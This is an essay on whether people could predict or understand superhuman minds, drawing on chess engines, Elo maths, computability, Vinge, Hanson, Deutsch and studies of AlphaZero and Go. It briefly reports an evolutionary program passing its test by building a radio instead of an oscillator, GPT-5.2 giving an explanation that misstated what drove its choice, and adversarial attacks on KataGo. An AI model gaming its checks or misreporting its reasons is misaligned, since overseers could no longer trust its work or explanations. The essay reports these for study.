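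The step from predicting good moves to playing them also has a small gap. A commenter in *more on predicting agents* imagines that Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours independence, and that each knows exactly what the other will do. Each thinks their own way works better, so neither copies the other, even though one of them is wrong. Bob could therefore predict Alice perfectly and still do worse than her. This doesn't matter much in chess, since anyone who has lost to Deep Blue has a good reason to copy it, but it could matter with a superhuman mind whose decisions looked foolish to the people predicting them.

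Matching a mind's intelligence isn't enough to predict it, either. Two equally strong grandmasters often surprise each other, because predicting an opponent's exact moves requires anticipating habits and errors as well as good moves. Unpredictability also isn't a measure of intelligence, since a random number generator is harder to predict than any grandmaster but has no intelligence.

### Uncertain moves and a predictable result

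Suppose a club player rated 2000 faces a chess engine rated 2800. Another club player is watching, sees five plausible moves for the engine, and gives each a probability of 0.2. If every turn is like this, the onlooker's chance of guessing 40 of the engine's moves in a row is about 1 in 10²⁸.

The result is much easier to forecast. Chess players use Elo ratings, a system that converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the stronger player leads by D points, that player's expected score is

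E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A draw counts as half a point, so to average 0.99 the engine must win about 98% of its games if it draws the rest, and more if it loses any. For a lead of 200 points, E is 0.76. The formula is rough for very unequal players, because a player who wins every game could be slightly or enormously better than the rating gap suggests, but this hardly affects the forecast that the engine will win.

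Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take but confident of the result it will achieve. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the Read the Sequences site. He is too weak at chess to tell Kasparov's moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of who will win.

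Arbital explains how this is possible, even though the moves produce the result, by imagining RandomBlue, a player that chooses its moves at random using the onlooker's own probabilities. Every turn, the onlooker is exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's move as about Deep Blue's. But only Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is really best, which the onlooker doesn't know. If one of the five plausible moves in each position is a serious mistake, Deep Blue will nearly always avoid it. RandomBlue will avoid it four times out of five, so it has only about an 11% chance of avoiding such mistakes for ten turns in a row.

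A surprising move by Deep Blue should therefore make its opponent expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue has probably seen something good that the opponent missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an introductory article from AISafety.info, makes a similar comparison with an opponent who picks random moves that look reasonable, and concludes that the result of that game would be truly uncertain.

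An onlooker with unlimited computing power would not have this problem, because they could follow every line of play to its end and would know both which moves were good and how the game would finish. Vingean uncertainty exists because real onlookers can't work out all the consequences of what they know.

### What it takes to predict the outcome

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. To make that prediction, he needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city.

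A prediction of this kind changes or fails if the mind's goal is unknown, if the mind isn't capable enough to reach it, or if it faces an opponent of equal strength.

Predicting an outcome this way requires knowing the agent's goal. If the friend might be driving to the airport or to a surprise party, the onlooker can't tell which from how well the friend drives. In chess, an engine could use all its skill to get itself checkmated. If the onlooker thinks the engine is equally likely to be trying to win or to lose, its expected score falls from 0.99 to about 0.5, although it is as strong as before. People can still infer something about an agent whose goal they don't know, because some means, such as acquiring energy, are useful for many different goals.

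People can also be wrong about what goal they have set. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell asked an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted that the program would meet its test while wrongly expecting it to design a new oscillator.

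Greater intelligence does not always make a win possible. A chess player with only a king can never deliver checkmate, whatever the player's rating. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides always leads to a draw, so a superintelligence would only draw against a child who made no mistakes. An onlooker can still predict these results, but from the rules rather than the player's intelligence. Outside games, people often don't know what is achievable. Someone could be sure that a superhuman mind was trying to stop human ageing and still have no idea whether it would succeed.

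When two players are equally strong, D is zero and the formula gives each an expected score of 0.5. An onlooker watching two identical superhuman engines can predict neither the moves nor the winner. The engines could average 0.5 by drawing every game or by each winning half. If several superhuman minds had conflicting aims, knowing all their aims would not be enough to predict which mind would get its way.

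Even when all three conditions hold, the forecast may not cover what people care about. Someone can confidently predict that Black will win without knowing which pieces will survive, because Black's goal does not depend on which ones do. Similarly, people living alongside a superhuman mind might care most about a side effect of its plans, such as what happens to a city, and they might not be able to predict that from its goal.

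Chess also sets unusually clear limits on what a player can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over. A superhuman mind in the wider world would not be confined to a short list of legal moves. Its results could still be predictable, but anyone who relies on the chess example has to explain how they know the mind's goal, abilities and opponents.

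### When the world itself is hard to predict

Some critics doubt that greater intelligence would bring much greater control. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, argues that the main purpose of thinking is to predict the future and plan for it, and that the world limits how far any mind can do this. Many systems are chaotic, so a tiny error in measuring their starting point grows until the forecast is useless.

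The paper demonstrates this with a simple rule. Start with x = 0.5, and each second replace x by x² − 1.9. The value jumps around without ever repeating. If a forecaster's starting measurement is wrong by one part in ten billion, the forecast stays good for a little under 50 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this only to 74 seconds. In general, the time for which a forecast remains useful is roughly

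T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

where δ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Because of the logarithm, dividing the error by ten always adds the same amount of time, about four seconds in this example. The paper cites research on weather that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the data become, and it would apply to every intelligent being.

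If this is right, the prediction "it will get what it wants" is much less reliable in the world than in chess. But the argument doesn't help the strong claim much, because the obstacle is chaos, which existed before superhuman minds and limits them too. The argument also gives us a prediction about superhuman minds, which is that none of them will forecast local weather a month ahead.

The paper goes too far when it concludes that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at planning. An agent can often control a result without forecasting far ahead. A driver can't predict every gust of wind, but can keep correcting the steering. People also build roofs without knowing which days it will rain.

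The paper's own chess evidence points the same way. In its test, the engine Stockfish searched different numbers of moves ahead from 100 middlegame positions. It was no more likely to find the best move when it searched about a billion positions than when it searched about eight million. But a still longer Stockfish search determined which moves counted as best, so the test would have counted a brilliant move as an error if Stockfish could not detect its strength. The paper mentions that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had decisively beaten Stockfish in a long match.

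Small advantages accumulate. According to the paper, a player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games. A score of 65% corresponds to a lead of about 108 Elo points. If each of eight successive improvements gave a lead of that size, and the leads added up in the usual way, the final version would score about 99% against the original. So even with diminishing returns on each move, a player can be almost certain to win the game.

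### Vinge's Principle

Deep Blue's programmers had to judge their design without knowing which moves it would make. If they could have foreseen every move, the machine would have played no better than they could. Arbital calls this Vinge's Principle: where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one, so a designer must approve a more capable successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

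The programmers could still have good reasons for their approval. They knew the program searched possible continuations and chose the moves that scored best, so they knew its moves were aimed at winning. They could also be sure it would never move a bishop like a knight, since it considered only legal moves. A designer can therefore rule out a class of actions without predicting which of the others the machine will take.

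The principle becomes more important if machines design their own successors. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an AI system that must decide whether to build something more intelligent than itself. It can't check what the successor would do in every situation; if it could, the successor would add nothing. It has to rely on general reasoning, for instance that the successor will take only actions that pass a certain test. Soares and Fallenstein liken this to checking an artificial general that has to run a whole war, as opposed to checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement.

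Such reasoning runs into a problem in mathematical logic. An AI system that required proof before acting might argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons in the same way, and that the successor's conclusions are therefore sound too. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The AI therefore can't prove that a successor with the same rules of proof will never reach a false conclusion. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Soares and Fallenstein describe partial solutions in simplified models.

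This limits how certain a designer can be, even when the successor is no more intelligent than its designer. The designer may still know something about the successor. People trust bridges, colleagues and chess programs without a proof of this kind, and would have to decide how far to extend that trust when the stakes are higher.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the Deep Blue argument into a general proof. He defines the unpredictability of AI as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. To prove it, he supposes that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent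 than any person.

The words "precisely and consistently" make the result much narrower than the paper's title, *Unpredictability of AI*, suggests. The proof shows that no unaided person can name every decision of a superintelligence in advance. It does not establish how many decisions people could get right, and it does not cover the results of those decisions. Yampolskiy accepts this and writes that people may still do better than chance. He compares the situation to physics, where we can often predict how a process will turn out without following each atom.

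The proof also depends on treating intelligence as the ability to make certain decisions, so that anyone who could produce the decisions would have the intelligence. That is reasonable for Deep Blue, whose skill is choosing good moves. It is less clearly reasonable for a mind that can also explain, invent and learn, and the example of Alice and Bob shows that a person might have the right prediction and make no use of it.

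Much of the paper reviews what other writers thought people could predict. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's expectation that a superintelligence would spread through space, and Nielsen's suggestion that the laws of physics could exclude some futures. He also quotes an argument from Arbital that we can know some limits because we know a subject well. We understand chemistry well enough, for example, to be confident that no mind could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. But he also cites writers who found even existing programs hard to predict, including some that are less capable than people but search where people don't look.

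Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe, though people can make it safer. The proof doesn't establish this, because guaranteeing that a system will avoid some class of harmful actions doesn't require predicting exactly what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, knew that it would make only legal moves. A comparable guarantee for a superhuman mind might be impossible for other reasons, such as the difficulty of saying which actions are harmful, but that would need a separate argument.

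Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent surprises a predictor in proportion to how much more intelligent it is than the predictor. RandomBlue is a counterexample because it plays worse than the onlooker but surprises the onlooker at least as often as Deep Blue does.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy also appeals to results in computer science about what no program can determine. The best known is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is known as the halting problem.

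If a program H always gave the right answer, a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H answers that it would stop, D runs forever. If H answers that it would run forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong about D and no such H can exist.

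Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on a program's results and not on how it is written, then no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is producing the number 7 for at least one input.

These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but not a correct answer for a particular one. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will clearly stop. The theorems also concern programs that might run forever. Deep Blue had to choose a move within a time limit, so a person with a copy could run it for that long and find out what it chose.

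The theorems also have nothing to do with superior intelligence. Apart from its use of H, the program D is a few lines long and does nothing clever. Very simple programs can be hard to predict in practice too. A Turing machine is a basic model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One with only five internal states and two symbols, starting from a blank tape, stops after 47,176,870 steps. Researchers proved only in 2024 that no other machine of that size runs longer before stopping. A superhuman mind that is itself a computer program could not solve the halting problem for all programs any more than people can.

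If these theorems made the world after superhuman intelligence unknowable, they would also make a world with ordinary software unknowable. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) more or less accepts this, writing that every aspect of the world is fundamentally unpredictable. On this view, a prediction is a shortcut to an answer, and there are fewer shortcuts than processes. A superintelligence would then be unpredictable in the same way as a tornado, so its arrival would not be the special break in history that the strong claim needs.

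A process may have features that are easy to forecast even if there is no shortcut to predicting it exactly. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, running every step seems to be the only way to find the exact pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these by ignoring the fine detail.

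### Experiments on predicting capable systems

Chess gives the most direct test of whether people can foresee a superhuman player's moves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) asked grandmasters to solve puzzles built from AlphaZero's play. In one position AlphaZero, playing Black, moved a bishop to f5. One grandmaster moved it to h5 after also considering a capture on f3 and a queen move, so AlphaZero's move was not among the three candidates. After seeing how AlphaZero played, this grandmaster improved by two puzzles out of four. This result covers only one player and a few positions, but it fits the argument about Deep Blue, including the point that predictions can be partly right.

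People can also fail to predict a machine that isn't beyond them. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, recruited 300 people in the United States and gave them nine small economic decisions, such as how much money to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user in those situations and one more. They earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of the average choice of GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in January 2025. These are some of the averages:

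| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Guess in a game where the winner is nearest to two-thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 |

He and colleagues scored the average predictions on a scale where 0 matched the average human choice and 1 matched GPT-4o's. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so people had mostly predicted that GPT-4o would behave like a person. Each participant's predictions also leaned towards their own choices. Participants with more experience of AI did no better. In a second experiment, another 300 participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately.

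None of these decisions required superhuman intelligence, and an onlooker who had seen a few hundred of GPT-4o's answers could have predicted its averages well. The participants misunderstood the model and received no feedback that might have corrected them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overestimate how much AI resembles them, but weak evidence that a lack of intelligence prevents prediction.

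Smaller AI models can predict some of the behaviour of larger ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then among the strongest available. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with a certain profile had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five predictor models, several of them much smaller, then predicted the tested model's answer for a case that differed from the first in at most two features. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it, across 7,000 pairs of questions.

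Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on the model that gave them. To compare models, Mayne and colleagues calculated the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed, which was between 11% and 37%. A weaker predictor can therefore use a stronger model's explanations to learn something useful about how it decides.

Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 5 to 15% of cases, all five gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In a story about a car with failed brakes, for example, GPT-5.2 let the car drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women. More capable models' explanations were not more misleading in this test. All five predictors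 were wrong in around 15% of cases for the smallest models and around 7% for the leading ones.

Other experiments test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself, the one case where predictor and target match exactly. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage, with a model's own explanations scoring 2 to 4 percentage points higher on their measure than those written by other models that had given the same answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) similarly found that models estimated the probabilities of their own outputs better than other models could. But *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a stronger Qwen model could explain a Llama model's behaviour better than Llama could, although another pair of models showed some advantage for self-prediction.

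Similarity between minds may explain part of this disagreement. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work which found that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and that they predict themselves no better than this resemblance would suggest. If the same holds for people, a superhuman mind that thought like a human would be easier for people to predict than an equally capable one that did not.

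In all the tests on language models, the researchers made prediction easier by fixing the possible answers in advance. The stronger system could surprise the predictor only by choosing a different item from a known list. The grandmaster who overlooked AlphaZero's bishop move could also have found it by listing the legal moves. A superhuman mind acting in the world might do something that no human predictor had thought to list.

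## Could people understand minds far more capable than their own?

Predicting something and understanding it are different abilities, and people can have either one without the other. Babylonian astronomers found a cycle of about 18 years in their records and used it to predict when an eclipse of the moon was possible, apparently without knowing that the earth's shadow causes eclipses. Geologists know that the plates of the earth's crust stick, build up strain and then slip, but they can't predict the day a fault will slip.

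Evidence that people could understand superhuman minds would count against Vinge's mild claim, which is about understanding, but it would not by itself refute the strong unknowability claim, because that claim is about prediction.

### The goldfish comparison

Vinge thought that posthumans, the superhuman successors of people, might be as far above us as we are above goldfish. A goldfish can share a room with its owner for years and never learn what a job or a telephone is. In an email from the public discussion after the symposium, Vinge wrote that the coming change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

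In his symposium comment, Hanson objected that this ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that no creature can understand one several levels above it. He thought goldfish fail to understand people simply because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything, including other goldfish.

Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a very wide range of claims. Hanson argued that our ancestors became general in this sense when they acquired language. In his view, how well one mind can understand the general nature of another has since depended mainly on how much it knows about minds, and people have whole sciences on the subject. He also noted that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He granted that the most successful new minds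 might require concepts nobody has yet, but saw little reason to think people couldn't develop those concepts or learn them from others.

Hanson's argument shows that people don't share the goldfish's particular handicap, but not that they will find the right concepts in any given time. People had fully general languages for tens of thousands of years while knowing almost nothing about how their own brains worked. Hanson also argued only that people could understand a mind's general nature, as Deep Blue's programmers understood their machine's.

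Chimpanzees are a harder case for Hanson than goldfish. They can keep track of what other chimpanzees see and want, yet no chimpanzee will ever understand a stock exchange. If evolution could produce one large step between chimpanzees and people, there might be another such step above people. Hanson's argument works only if the step to full generality is the last of its kind.

### Minds that can understand anything

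Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, argued that there is no further threshold above the human one. He proposed that undamaged human beings and all other thinking creatures "share the same area of comprehensibility". He compared a human mind and a superhuman one to computers with four kilobytes and 16 megabytes of memory. The smaller machine is slower and runs out of room, but the larger machine's programs are not different in kind. A difference in kind would be like that between a wristwatch and a computer. Sullivan had seen no evidence of such a gap above people, though he added that he might never know if he was wrong.

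The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, makes a similar case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that any being can understand. He observes that a system can become universal through a fairly small change. For example, a writing system with a separate sign for each word can record only those words, while an alphabet can also record words that nobody has coined yet. Deutsch thinks human creativity became universal through a similar change. An artificial mind could still have more speed and memory, but people could use technology to increase their own.

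Deutsch believes that people can understand everything, but also that the long-term future is largely unforeseeable. He argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. This argument would apply even if no superhuman mind ever existed.

Much of the appeal of the argument for universal understanding comes from Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given a description of the other machine and enough time and memory. So if a superhuman mind is a computation, a patient person could in principle work through its thoughts by hand, just as they could work through Deep Blue's program.

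Yudkowsky replied to Sullivan in 1998 that working through a process is different from understanding it. He imagined a process so complicated that no machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ internal states could reproduce its output. A person could apply its rules one at a time but couldn't represent what the whole process was doing, because the human brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between nerve cells). A dog trained to move the symbols around would understand none of it. Yudkowsky thought that even if he simulated another person's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts.

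Simulating a brain by hand would also be far slower than working through Deep Blue's search. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses passes one signal per second, a person who worked out one signal per second would need about three million years to simulate one second of thinking.

Yudkowsky was right that simulating something isn't the same as understanding it, but his example of an enormous process whose output no smaller machine can reproduce is a poor model of a mind. Such an output has no shorter description. The same is true of a long enough string of random digits, which contains nothing to understand. Minds have patterns that allow a shorter description. Nobody can picture all the synapses in a human brain, yet psychologists know a good deal about how memory works.

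He also argued, more convincingly, that people may be unable to understand even a fairly short program if too many of its parts affect one another at once. Thirty components form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. If most of those combinations matter, no one can keep them all in mind, and leaving some out may give the wrong answer.

Deutsch's view suggests the reply that people overcome such limits with better notation, computers and theories that simplify complicated problems. They have often done so. But nothing comparable to Turing's proof that universal machines can run any program shows that universal explainers can find a manageable explanation of everything, so Deutsch's thesis is a conjecture, though the history of science so far supports it.

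### Understanding that comes too late

Sullivan said that an open-minded person could understand anything a superhuman mind did, "given time and data". He accepted that a "practical singularity" could happen, in which beings that think a thousand times faster than people overwhelm them.

The time needed to understand a far more capable mind's work is a serious difficulty. If the mind worked a thousand times faster than a human researcher, and a person could follow its work only as fast as a human researcher could have done it, the person would need about 2.7 years to follow one day of its work.

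People could keep up with a much faster mind better than its speed alone suggests, because people learn things much faster than others discovered them. Students learn in a year the calculus that took mathematicians generations to develop. If a mind worked a thousand times faster than a human researcher, and people could learn its results a hundred times faster than a researcher would find them, they would need ten days to learn one day of its work. They would still fall further behind each day, unless they divided the learning among themselves or settled for summaries.

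Nobody can explain a superhuman mind's ideas to forecasters before it has had them. A clever person in 1700 could have understood a radio if somebody from 1900 had explained it, but this ability would not have helped anyone in 1700 foresee radio. So even if Hanson, Sullivan and Deutsch are right, their conclusion mostly helps people who live alongside superhuman minds. Forecasters today learn only that no part of the subject can be ruled out in advance as beyond human understanding, which is a reason to keep thinking about it.

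People can often predict what something will do without fully understanding it. Passengers correctly predict that a Boeing 747 will fly, although Sullivan mentioned in the emails that he had heard no single person fully understands a 747 or Microsoft Excel. He saw large companies as superhuman minds of a sort, which already make things too complicated for any one employee to understand.

But a Boeing 747 is an easy case because engineers had to divide it into parts that individual people could understand in order to build it. A superhuman designer wouldn't need to do this, and might produce something more like Bird and Layzell's accidental radio, which didn't divide neatly into parts.

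### What insects know about people

Hal Finney, a software developer who took part in the email discussion, accepted that the gap between posthumans and people might be as wide as the one between people and insects, but he denied that this would make posthumans wholly unpredictable. Insects probably don't understand anything in the human sense, but their instincts amount to a simple model of the world, so Finney asked whether that model works for the parts of the world that contain people.

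He thought it works fairly well. A butterfly flies away from large animals, including people. This amounts to a useful prediction, since some people try to catch butterflies, even though the butterfly knows nothing about hobbies or museums. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long lived off human beings without knowing what a house is. According to Finney and colleagues, he cautiously concluded that we may be able to predict aspects of posthuman behaviour that are simple enough for us to describe, even if we can't imagine posthumans' mental lives.

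Finney's argument refutes the idea that a vast difference in intelligence rules out all prediction, but it leaves open whether the remaining predictions would be the ones that matter. The Rocky Mountain locust once formed some of the largest swarms recorded in North America. It died out at the start of the twentieth century, probably because farmers ploughed and grazed the river valleys where it bred, and its instincts could not have represented a plough. Cockroach poison works because cockroaches follow a simple rule about food that is usually reliable.

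Insects also had the advantage that natural selection fitted their instincts to large animals over millions of years, killing those whose instincts were wrong. People would meet the first superhuman minds with no such history, but unlike locusts, they can reason about a danger before it arrives.

### Concepts that people might lack

Vinge resisted Hanson's argument mainly because of what he thought superhuman minds would be like. He told Hanson that his intuitions drew on an analogy with distributed systems, in which a program runs as separate processes on many computers. In the emails, he imagined scaling up such a system until some of its processes were at least as powerful as a human mind, which he thought would do "weird things" to the idea of a self that persists over time. He also compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child, who could be called an enhanced embryo, though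 that description leaves out nearly everything.

Human minds had been flexible enough to absorb past changes in technology. Vinge expected this change to be greater, but that is the point in dispute. His embryo analogy doesn't help him much either, because an embryo, like a goldfish, doesn't understand anything. His point about the self is better, since it gives a specific reason to think that the ordinary concept of a person will fit badly. Even so, Vinge described the difficulty in plain English. People also have some practice with agents that split and merge, since, as Sullivan pointed out, companies in Silicon Valley do it all the time.

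Vinge also described a kind of superhuman mind that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a human's, but it would draw on unconscious processes that coordinated enormous amounts of information. To us it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People could presumably talk to it about what it wanted, but they, and perhaps the mind itself, could not trace how it reached its conclusions.

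Philosophers have given more general reasons to think that human concepts have limits. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn argued that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to some fact, meaning that its ways of forming concepts will never lead it to grasp that fact. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, people can grasp things that monkeys can't, and McGinn saw no reason why the series should end with a creature that can grasp everything. His example was consciousness. We observe our experiences by looking inward and our brain cells by examining the brain, but neither method shows us both. He concluded that we have no way of reaching the concept that would connect them.

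Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), imagined people who never develop past a mental age of nine. They could talk and reason but would never understand general relativity, and beings might exist whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds theirs. This is a better comparison than the goldfish because nine-year-olds pass Hanson's test, since they have language and can think abstractly, but some ideas are still beyond them.

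McGinn's and Nagel's arguments make it plausible that human understanding has limits, but they don't show where those limits are. Nobody can give an example of an idea that people can't grasp, since giving the example would require grasping it. Scientists' failure to explain consciousness so far is weak evidence that they never will. People can also sometimes predict what a more capable mind will do without fully understanding it. For example, nine-year-olds who can't follow a mortgage application are quite good at predicting which requests their parents will refuse.

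Even if people can never understand some aspect of a mind, they may still be able to predict its behavior. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel argued that we could never learn from science how the world feels to a bat, which finds its way by echoes. Yet biologists can predict that a hunting bat will call faster and faster as it closes in on an insect.

Bostrom made the same point about posthumans in the symposium. Suppose they wanted to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. We could predict many of the things they would do to achieve this, even if we couldn't imagine the experiences they created. In that respect they might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Bostrom admitted that it might be hard to work out which physical arrangement of the universe would contain the most pleasure, but that is a problem of calculation, and knowing how the pleasure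 felt would not solve it.

### What grandmasters learned from a chess program

Programs that already surpass people at a single task allow a more direct test. Researchers can take an idea from such a program that experts don't have, try to teach it to them, and see whether they can use it.

AlphaZero taught itself chess, so it could not have copied its ideas from people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts nonetheless showed up in the numbers inside its neural network. This suggests that the demands of a task can lead very different minds to some of the same ideas. But researchers who search for human concepts will not find the concepts that people lack.

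Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not. According to the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, they first searched the network for patterns of activity that accompany particular plans. They kept the patterns that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. Then they tried to teach each one to another AI system that didn't know it, and discarded those that were hard to teach.

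Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of human chess. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint gives percentages, which correspond to these scores:

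| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster failed to predict AlphaZero's move but later understood it. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and was ready to retreat it. The pawn's advance weakened Black's position near the king, and in one line of play this allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained what was wrong with Black's reply.

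Other lessons failed, including one on a concept that involved gaining space on the board while behind in material. Before the lesson, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this theme. Afterwards, the same grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle because the opponent could hold on to an extra pawn.

The scores are encouraging but weak evidence of learning. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group solved the final puzzles without the lesson, so those puzzles may have been easier. But the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose something else, which suggests they had learned more than their scores reflect.

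A larger limitation is that the researchers discarded the concepts that were hard to teach, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It does support their conclusion that machines can teach something new to the best human players.

### Go after AlphaGo

The game of Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. Strong Go programs later became available to everyone, and professionals began to study with them.

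Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the moves the program would have chosen. Human play improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and those new moves became better.

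Some of this may be memorisation. A professional can memorise the openings a program plays most often without knowing why they work. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found improvement, especially among younger players, but they studied only the first 30 moves of each of about 25,000 games, where memory helps most. Even so, a player needs some understanding to continue once the opponent departs from a memorised opening.

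People have learned to exploit a superhuman program's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program learned to lure KataGo into letting a large encircled group of stones die, and won more than 97% of its games. Human experts understood the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help, though they remained much weaker than KataGo at ordinary Go. So people can understand an important fact about a mind without matching its general ability, although in this case it took another machine to find it.

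### Proofs that people can check

Finding an idea and checking it are more clearly separate in mathematics than in any game. A proof may take years to find, but once somebody has written it in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, can check each step.

In January 2026, two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, produced a Lean proof that settled a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős about when one product of factorials divides another. Nat Sothanaphan then rewrote it as ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). The argument is elementary and relies on a nineteenth-century theorem about how often a prime number divides certain whole numbers. Mathematicians who had not found the proof themselves could read it and understand why it worked.

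Being able to check a proof doesn't always mean understanding it. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that if you colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, there will always be three numbers of the same colour that satisfy a² + b² = c². Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. Another program can verify it, but no person will read it, and it doesn't explain why such a trio first becomes unavoidable at 7,825. If superhuman mathematicians produced mostly proofs like this, people would know that many new theorems were true without understanding why.

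Checked proofs are also of little use to a forecaster, since people can check a proof only after a machine has found it. They would help people who live alongside superhuman minds, who could rely on a result without trusting its source. Those people would still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

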